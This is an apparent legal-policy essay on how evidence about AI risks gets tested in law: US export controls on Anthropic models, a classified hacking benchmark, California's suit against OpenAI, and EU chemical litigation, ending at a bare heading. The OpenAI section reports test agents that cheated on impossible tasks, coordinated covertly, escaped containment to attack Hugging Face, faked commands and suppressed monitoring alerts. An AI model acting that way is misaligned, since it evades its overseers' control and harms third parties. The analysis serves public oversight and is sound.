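Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce sends to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce doesn't publish these letters, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on June 16.

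The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds given in the letter. One was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but it could find no precedent for the letter's coverage of every foreign person in the world, including those in allied countries.

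The other ground was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", but only on technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a notice and comment period. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was comparing it with a licence application, which other departments help to review. His testimony didn't establish whether anyone had properly identified the models as an emerging technology.

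Using a model over the internet may not be an export. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a Fable 5 user sees only answers, never the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

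The government could reply that access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign company could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a cyberweapon. That reply would fit a ban on certain outputs better than Lutnick's letter, which covered the models as a whole.

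### What a court could have reviewed

In the benzene and ethylene oxide cases, companies could ask a court whether the agency had explained its decision and supported it with evidence. Export-control law removes that option. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (section 4821) exempts export-control functions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. Section 553 requires notice and comment for new rules, and sections 701 to 706 let courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported. Two exceptions elsewhere in the law don't cover a licence requirement like this one. Section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, is not on the list, so someone could still request the records, though agencies can withhold classified material.

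Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers, but the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that is. Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over forced labour, and the company said the department had not given the "specific and articulable facts" its own regulation required. The court refused to examine the facts. A challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and judges defer to the government even more than usual on national security. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

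Most of the objections to the June letter would therefore have been much weaker in court than they look. It is reasonable to ask whether access is an export, but the text is unclear, so it doesn't clearly prohibit the agency from treating access as one. The D.C. Circuit also doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulation can make an action *ultra vires*, so the mismatch between a few listed countries and the whole world might not have helped a challenger.

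Anthropic's best argument may have been in section 4817. Under that section, the Secretary "may not control" technology described in another statute, section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats the export regulations as lacking this limit, but section 4817 expressly applies it to emerging technologies. Anthropic would still have had to persuade a judge that an AI model is informational material, and then defeat the letter's other legal ground.

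The quality of the evidence would hardly have mattered in an *ultra vires* case. The judge would probably not have considered even proof that Haiku 4.5 could do everything in Amazon's report. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, that proof would have been powerful, because the department would have had to explain why it restricted only Anthropic's models.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the restriction, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk and the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would get the restriction lifted. A judge reviewing an ordinary rule would have asked much the same but, unlike the four members, could also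 have set the rule aside if the answers were poor.

Anthropic's other options were to apply for licences, which was hopeless for a product with hundreds of millions of users, or to ignore the letter and risk penalties. Negotiation was faster than any of these. The textile company had been on Commerce's list for two years when the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the ruling concerned only a temporary order. Anthropic was losing business every day, and it could change the classifier itself. The government also had a reason to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

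Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 was informational material. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on the order.

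Anthropic had more success against the Pentagon, which labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the sanctions and, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Courts can protect a company even when the government cites national security, but that dispute was about contract terms and the limits of executive power rather than what a model could do. To win the same way over Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed evidence that Commerce was punishing it, which some observers suspected and the administration's allies denied.

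### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to create a more regular process. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days and to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of classified systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and NIST has only a consulting role.

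Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

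Lutnick's licence requirement is probably legally consistent with that sentence, despite the apparent contradiction, because the sentence limits only what agencies may do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves powers that other laws give them. But the scheme is less voluntary in practice than it looks. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer ignored the order's process. OpenAI had already limited its release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June, at the government's request.

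The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before a developer releases a model widely, the tests measure whether it can carry out cyberattacks. The order did not publicly define a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also doesn't say what happens if the government's testers and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out, a question the Brennan Center raises.

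The framework might not have prevented the June dispute. A benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was extremely good at it. The two sides disagreed about how well Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public, and measuring that requires a different test.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

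On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish again. He supported the NSA's new role but argued that CAISI's public findings help other researchers build better tests, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

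CAISI published again in July, releasing its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Anyone could already download that model, so the assessment's publication doesn't show that officials would allow a similar report on an unreleased American model. The centre became CAISSI between July and late November. It remains part of NIST, so NIST's information-quality rules still apply to what it publishes.

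The IQA covers only what an agency disseminates, so it doesn't apply to results that an agency keeps inside the government or sends privately to a developer. CAISI's retest of Fable 5 is therefore not covered, because CAISI published nothing about it, although Anthropic published a sentence. Lutnick's letter isn't covered either, even though Bloomberg printed it, because the department did not choose to distribute it. The scores on the classified benchmark will be exempt for the same reason, including when the NSA shares them with a developer.

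Oddly, DeepSeek can ask NIST to correct CAISI's reports, which have caused it only bad publicity, while Anthropic lost the use of its best product for more than two weeks and had no published information to correct. Limiting the IQA to public information is usually sensible, because a company can normally go to court if an agency acts against it on unpublished information. Export-control law removes most of that protection, and the IQA was not designed to replace it.

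### Secrecy and outside checking

The government has good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. The tests may also contain working attacks on software that people still use, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them.

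But Hickok, who runs the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, points out that secrecy makes the decisions very hard to contest. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Researchers won't know where the threshold is, how the agencies chose it or whether they apply it evenly. Some of a model's developers may not learn its score if they lack security clearance.

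Much of this information would be useless to an attacker. The NSA could keep the benchmark's tasks secret and still publish how many there are, how it chose them, the margin of error on a typical score, and roughly what a model at the threshold can do that a skilled person can't. An outside reader could then at least tell whether the difference in scores between a covered model and an uncovered one was larger than chance would explain.

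Someone with clearance would still have to check the scoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside checks for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. These centres already do classified work for the agencies, have the staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

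This would catch many technical errors, such as a scoring program that counts half-finished attacks. It would be less useful against political pressure. Several of these centres depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. Giving Congress's auditors access to the assessors' reports would reduce that problem, since the auditors don't work for the president.

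An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that Congress create a review agency. The government would bear the burden of proof, and no restriction could continue without an independently validated finding and a written decision. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review the result.

Because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm while the assessors were still working, the agency could restrict it first and validate the finding afterwards. The order would have to expire if the finding wasn't validated within a week or two, which should be enough time to test evidence like Amazon's. Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that it had already reviewed a report of the bypass and checked that other models could do the same. An independent laboratory with access to the models could probably have tested that claim within days.

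## California's suit against OpenAI and the rules on expert evidence

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's AI agents had carried out the attack in July during a test. Both sides in this case can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to exclude each other's experts, whereas Anthropic would have had little chance of getting a court to examine the evidence behind the Fable 5 restriction.

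### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it puts on its products, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored testing.

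OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of profits, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in penalties. Counting each misled customer as a violation could produce a much larger sum. The court orders may matter more than the money, since a judge could set conditions for how OpenAI tests its models.

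*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) lends some support to his first point, reporting that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. But if the whole industry knew about the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

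### METR's investigation as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

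OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging notes through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

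Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face thought they were trying to get the answers to the test, and OpenAI gave a similar account, according to KQED. The number of agents involved is better established than their motive. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret them. The same OpenAI model accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had also faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, although the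 fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

California doesn't need the report to prove that the attack happened, because OpenAI admits it. The report is less helpful on the harder questions of what OpenAI should have expected and whether its precautions were adequate, because the investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Still, the report contains useful leads. A model first gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, almost two weeks before the agents set up their main message board. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. If OpenAI's staff noticed this at the time, the attack looks much more foreseeable. If they found out only afterwards, California has to argue that they should have been looking for this behavior.

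Hearsay rules limit how California can use the report. An expert in a California court generally can't repeat another person's account of the facts of the case as though it were true. Bonta would probably have to call the investigators as witnesses, or get the transcripts from OpenAI and have an expert do a new analysis. The agents' messages may be easier to use, because California's Supreme Court held in a 2014 case about a traffic camera that a machine does not make a "statement" under the hearsay rules. A judge would have to decide whether this also applies to an agent's written reasoning.

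### What the state has to prove

California has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. A judge will probably decide the case without a jury. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and an appeals court said the same about public nuisance in a 2017 lead paint case.

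The deception claim requires the least technical evidence because it doesn't depend on measuring what a model can do. Bonta has to compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with the testing it did, and show that people were likely to be misled.

Foreseeability matters more to the nuisance claim, because it bears on whether OpenAI acted unreasonably. Bonta has to show that, more likely than not, OpenAI should have recognised a real danger of a break-in, even if the break-in itself was unlikely. The scale of the testing helps him. If each agent had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, and OpenAI ran 20,000 of them independently, the chance that at least one would escape was 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an escape rate of no more than about 2.6 in a million per agent. Supporting a rate that low by testing alone would take about 1.2 million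 consecutive trials without an escape. A company that tests at this scale therefore needs containment that holds even when agents try to escape.

One of the investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. OpenAI could quote this, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. Someone who was surprised that hundreds of agents organised themselves might still have expected a few to get out of a weak testing environment.

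An agency that wanted to make every developer isolate its tests would have to prove much more than California, which only has to prove what one company knew and did. The agency would need evidence about other companies' models and test environments, the size of the danger, and how far the rule would reduce it. Even California's narrower case is much easier to prove with a specific event to point to. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises an earlier suit in which a Hawaii resident tried to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. He also claimed a public nuisance, but he alleged broad harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety.

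The orders Bonta wants would make his case more like a rule, because a judge would have to decide whether the danger continues. The July attack is weaker evidence of continuing danger if OpenAI has since fixed its test environment, as it says it is doing. Bonta would probably need an expert and a capability evaluation to show that newer models could still get out of that environment.

### The rules on expert testimony

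For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. It suggested asking whether the method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the court added that a judge may exclude expert testimony if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

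Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out the federal test for expert testimony. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony would help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the judge must find each requirement more likely than not to be met, because some judges had been leaving these questions to juries.

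California's Supreme Court set out the state's approach to expert evidence in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and the state has never adopted *Daubert*. A small maker of dental implants, whose best annual profit was about $100,000, blamed the university for mishandling a clinical trial. Its expert estimated the lost profits at $200 million to over $1 billion by assuming that the company would have grown to rival the industry's leaders. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony. Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes an opinion if it relies on material that experts can't reasonably use, if that material doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if it is speculative. The judge may not choose between two reasonable opinions. California also still applies the older test of general acceptance to new scientific techniques.

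*Sargon* governs Bonta's suit because he filed it in state court. OpenAI would have trouble moving it to federal court, since the claims rest on state law and federal courts' power to hear disputes between citizens of different states doesn't cover suits by a state. But *Sargon* drew on *Joiner*, so a California judge is likely to ask many of the same questions as a federal judge.

### An expert who relies on a capability evaluation

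Suppose California's expert builds a copy of OpenAI's July test environment and runs GPT-5.6 Sol in it 40 times. The model escapes six times. The expert concludes that OpenAI should have expected an escape.

The method is testable because another expert could rerun the same environment. OpenAI could object that the expert tested the wrong model, since about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers. That objection would be weak if OpenAI refused to let the expert test the unreleased model, and the judge could order OpenAI to allow the test.

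The error rate favours the state's expert, even though the 15% escape rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. If the expert checks that the model reached the outside internet, the test will almost never record an escape that didn't happen. An OpenAI expert who cited earlier tests without an escape would find those tests' error rate harder to defend, because nobody knows how often they miss an ability.

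Peer review is a weakness for both sides, since many evaluations appear only in company documents. The Supreme Court did not require publication in *Daubert*, and California's expert can partly make up for the lack of it by giving OpenAI every evaluation transcript, which OpenAI's experts would probably examine more aggressively than a journal's reviewers would. The expert could address the standards factor by following NIST's draft guidance on evaluations and explaining any departures.

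Researchers broadly accept a verified escape as proof that a model can escape, but not a test's success rate as a forecast of how often the behavior will occur outside the test. If the judge treated the evaluation as a new scientific technique, the expert would therefore do better to testify about what the model can do than about how often it will do it.

The expert's biggest problem is the gap between the data and the opinion. The experiment shows that one model can escape from a copy of the environment, but not that OpenAI's agents were likely to try, or what OpenAI's staff knew in June. The improvised message boards would help show whether the agents were likely to try, but the state needs emails and witnesses to prove what the staff knew. Under *Sargon*, a judge would probably admit the opinion that a model could escape, but exclude an opinion, based only on the experiment, that OpenAI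 should have known. Exclusion would help OpenAI less than it would in a jury trial, because a judge sitting alone can hear weak testimony and give it little weight.

### Whether agencies should face the same test

In 2003 two lawyers, Alan Raul and Julie Zampa Dwyer, proposed a "regulatory *Daubert*", under which judges would apply principles similar to those in *Daubert* to the science behind agency rules. The idea is appealing because it seems odd to scrutinise one plaintiff's expert more closely than the studies behind a rule for a whole industry, and because agencies may favour evidence for the rules they want to issue.

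Thomas McGarity, a law professor and critic of the Information Quality Act, objected the same year that companies would attack studies one at a time, although agencies draw conclusions from all of them together. In *Joiner*, which illustrates his concern, an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on industrial chemicals. The trial judge found each study cited by the electrician's experts inadequate and excluded their testimony. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, pointed out that EPA assesses risks by weighing all the evidence, and that this is not inherently unscientific. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning from an expert who linked benzene to a rare leukaemia.

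An AI agency might have a benchmark with some leaked questions, a small uplift trial and a report of a real attack. A judge who considered each separately could exclude all three. Together they could still be persuasive, like the blood studies in the leaded petrol case, because their weaknesses differ. But five evaluations that use the same leaked questions are little more persuasive than one, so an agency that relies on the weight of evidence has to show that its sources don't share a flaw.

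The two kinds of review also have different purposes. *Daubert* was meant largely to keep jurors from being misled, whereas agencies have their own scientists and must answer public comments. Courts already check an agency's reasoning for gaps under arbitrary-and-capricious review, and excluding studies one by one would make good evidence easier to discard.

### SB 53 and the cost of candour

California also requires AI developers to produce documents that could become evidence against them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must publish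 summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much SB 53's reporting duty can leave out. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The faked commands might qualify, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could argue that faking commands on a small scale did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.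 On the first page of his complaint, Bonta cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53.

A published framework can still help California's case. If OpenAI promised close monitoring and didn't provide it, the promise is evidence of deception. The hearsay rules let California use OpenAI's statements against it, but they generally stop OpenAI from offering the same document to prove that its safeguards worked. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how juries in New Mexico and California saw internal documents in cases against Meta. The New Mexico documents included warnings from employees, which Meta had disregarded. The paper also identifies OpenAI's published system card as possible evidence in another lawsuit.

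Companies therefore have reasons to disclose less. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, so OpenAI's lawyers may be more cautious about the next disclosure. Wijk and colleagues admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but OpenAI's lawyers or Bonta's could question them about what they softened.

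Companies also take a risk by staying silent. The gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80 is now part of the case against OpenAI, and a company can't lawfully withhold what SB 53 requires it to disclose. The law is more likely to produce vague promises than complete silence, because each developer writes its own framework and faces penalties for breaking it. A promise that "appropriate" staff will monitor tests is much safer for a company than a promise that someone will review every alert within an hour, but it tells the public much less. The state could reduce this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, such as how quickly staff must respond to an alert.

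It could also protect some investigations after an incident. California generally bars evidence of later safety improvements as proof of earlier fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but many American courts don't extend such protection to the investigation. Federal law goes further for aviation. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages but leaves the underlying facts available. A similar rule for AI could protect investigators' conclusions but not the transcripts, and it should not protect what a company tells its customers about safety.

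## Titanium dioxide in the EU courts and the AI Act

In August 2025 the European Union's highest court upheld the annulment of a cancer warning on titanium dioxide, a common white pigment. The companies that sued won by showing that the European Commission's scientific advisers had left a relevant fact out of one calculation, and they didn't have to show that the pigment was safe. The EU courts will also hear any challenge to the Commission's new powers over AI models.

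### The rat study and the density of the dust

Titanium dioxide makes paint, plastics, toys and medicines white. In 2016 a French health agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) proposed a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen, in its *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017). The Commission adopted that category in a regulation published in February 2020, but only for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less. Such a classification identifies a hazard, meaning that a substance can cause cancer under some conditions, but doesn't estimate how many people will get cancer.

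The committee relied mainly on a 1995 experiment by Heinrich and colleagues. Female rats breathed air containing about 10 milligrams of titanium dioxide nanoparticles per cubic metre for 18 hours a day, five days a week, over two years, then clean air for six months. By the end, 13 of 100 exposed rats had developed adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, compared with one of 217 unexposed rats. Mice in the same experiment showed no increase, though they breathed the dust for a much shorter time.

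Chance can't explain the difference between the rats. The companies argued that the dust had overloaded the animals' lungs. Cells called macrophages normally swallow inhaled particles and carry them away. When they hold too much dust, they stop moving, the lung becomes inflamed, and tumours may follow. This might happen with any dust that doesn't dissolve. The committee accepted part of this argument. Driscoll (2022) notes in *Review of Lung Particle Overload, Rat Lung Cancer, and the Conclusions* that the committee refused to base a classification on an older study because the rats' exposure, 250 milligrams per cubic metre, was excessive. The committee therefore had to show that Heinrich's rats were less overloaded.

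To do so, it used a theory from the toxicologist Paul Morrow. The macrophages in a rat's lungs have a total volume of about 25 cubic millimetres. In Morrow's theory, the lungs clear dust more slowly once particles fill 6% of that volume, and almost stop clearing it at 60%. If the lungs hold *m* milligrams of dust with a density of *ρ* milligrams per cubic millimetre, the dust fills a share *m*/(25*ρ*) of the volume. Heinrich's rats had about 40 milligrams in their lungs, and solid titanium dioxide has a density of 4.3, which gives 40/(25 × 4.3), or 37%. The committee used a rule of thumb and got about 40%, which is also well below 60%.

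But nanoparticles clump together, and a clump has gaps in it, so it takes up more room than a solid grain of the same weight. The dust would have filled more than 60% of the macrophages' volume if the clumps had a density below about 2.7, which would happen if gaps made up more than about 38% of each clump. Equal-sized balls shaken together in a box leave gaps of about 36%, so fairly loose clumps could have exceeded the limit. The committee had noted the clumping earlier in the same opinion, when it discussed how the dust would settle in the lungs, but it didn't return to the point when it calculated the overload.

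### What the judges decided and what they left to scientists

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued the Commission, and several governments, including France and Sweden, joined the case on its side (General Court, *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, 2022). EU judges do not decide complex scientific questions, but they can annul a measure for a "manifest error of assessment", which usually means that the evidence could not plausibly support the conclusion or that the authority ignored something relevant.

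In November 2022, the General Court, which hears such cases first, found a manifest error. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court held that the committee had used a density always higher than that of the clumps, so its finding of an acceptable overload was "implausible". The Commission had made the same error by following the committee's opinion.

France and the Commission appealed. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the Court of Justice partly agreed with them. It held that the General Court had exceeded its role by deciding whether 4.3 was an appropriate density, which was a scientific question. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors, and that was enough to uphold the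 annulment. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, note that the court's adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, had recommended the opposite result. In Ćapeta's view, the General Court had simply disagreed with how the committee weighed the evidence.

Under this approach, a judge may find that an authority failed to consider clumping but may not decide how dense the clumps are. The legal scholar Bailleux thinks the distinction reveals a reluctance to review scientific errors openly. A judge needs some science to see that clumping is relevant, but in this case the judges needed very little. The committee had itself written that the particles clump, and anyone can work out that the same mass of a less dense material takes up more space. Measuring the density of a clump inside a rat's macrophage is much harder,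 and the Court of Justice left that to scientists.

In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the ruling contradictory and fears that it will invite more lawsuits from industry. That fear is partly reasonable, because every long assessment leaves something out. But to win, the companies had to find an omission that affected the decisive study. The classification's heavy reliance on that study was not enough, because the Court of Justice accepted that an authority can give one study decisive weight even when the law tells it to consider all the evidence.

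Neither court decided whether the pigment causes cancer in people. Driscoll describes a 2019 expert panel, which concluded that overload tumours seen only in rats do not imply a hazard for humans. Its members included employees of the chemical companies BASF and Evonik, but also Uwe Heinrich, who had led the rat study. ECHA's committee's answer to this argument was that some coal miners had accumulated as much dust per gram of lung as heavily overloaded rats. Driscoll replies that coal dust often contains quartz, which is itself toxic, so miners' lungs are weak evidence about titanium dioxide. If the committee had considered clumping, it might still have classified the pigment, and the classification might have survived a lawsuit. eco-INSTITUT (2025) notes that the labelling duty ended with the ruling, almost four years after companies had to start complying.

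### Acting before the science is certain

The pigment ruling still allows the Commission to act before the evidence is complete. EU law contains a precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. The principle covers public health, safety and the environment, whereas the precaution in the leaded petrol ruling was confined to one statute.

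The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew the drug's authorisation. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make a related human medicine useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the withdrawal in court.

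In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court now called the General Court upheld the ban. It held that an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or demand that a product carry no risk. Independent experts must first carry out a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and the available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they don't prove it. The Council could reject its own committee's conclusion if it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. It had given such reasons, relying partly on a Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in live rats.

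The evidence in *Pfizer* was arguably no stronger than the evidence on titanium dioxide, but the Council had considered the main objections to its evidence and explained why it would act anyway. Nobody at ECHA or the Commission had considered whether clumping changed the overload calculation. Under the precautionary principle, an authority can act with less certainty, but it must still consider facts that could change the result.

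The burden of proof depends on the law and the stage of the procedure. A company that wants approval for a new pesticide has to show that it meets the safety conditions. PAN Europe's *EU Court* quotes Court of Justice rulings that the pesticide regulation rests on the precautionary principle, so that products on the market do not harm people's health. But if the Commission wants to restrict a pesticide before its approval runs out, it has to show that the product no longer meets the conditions. In 2018 the General Court held that the Commission had done this for three neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. The Commission did not have to prove that the insecticides were killing colonies. Newer evidence and stricter methods had given it good reason to doubt the earlier finding of safety. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2021.

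On the same day in 2018, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it. An authority that relies on precaution must therefore also compare the likely effects of acting and not acting. The effects of restricting an AI model would include the loss of a tool that companies use to defend their networks.

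### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

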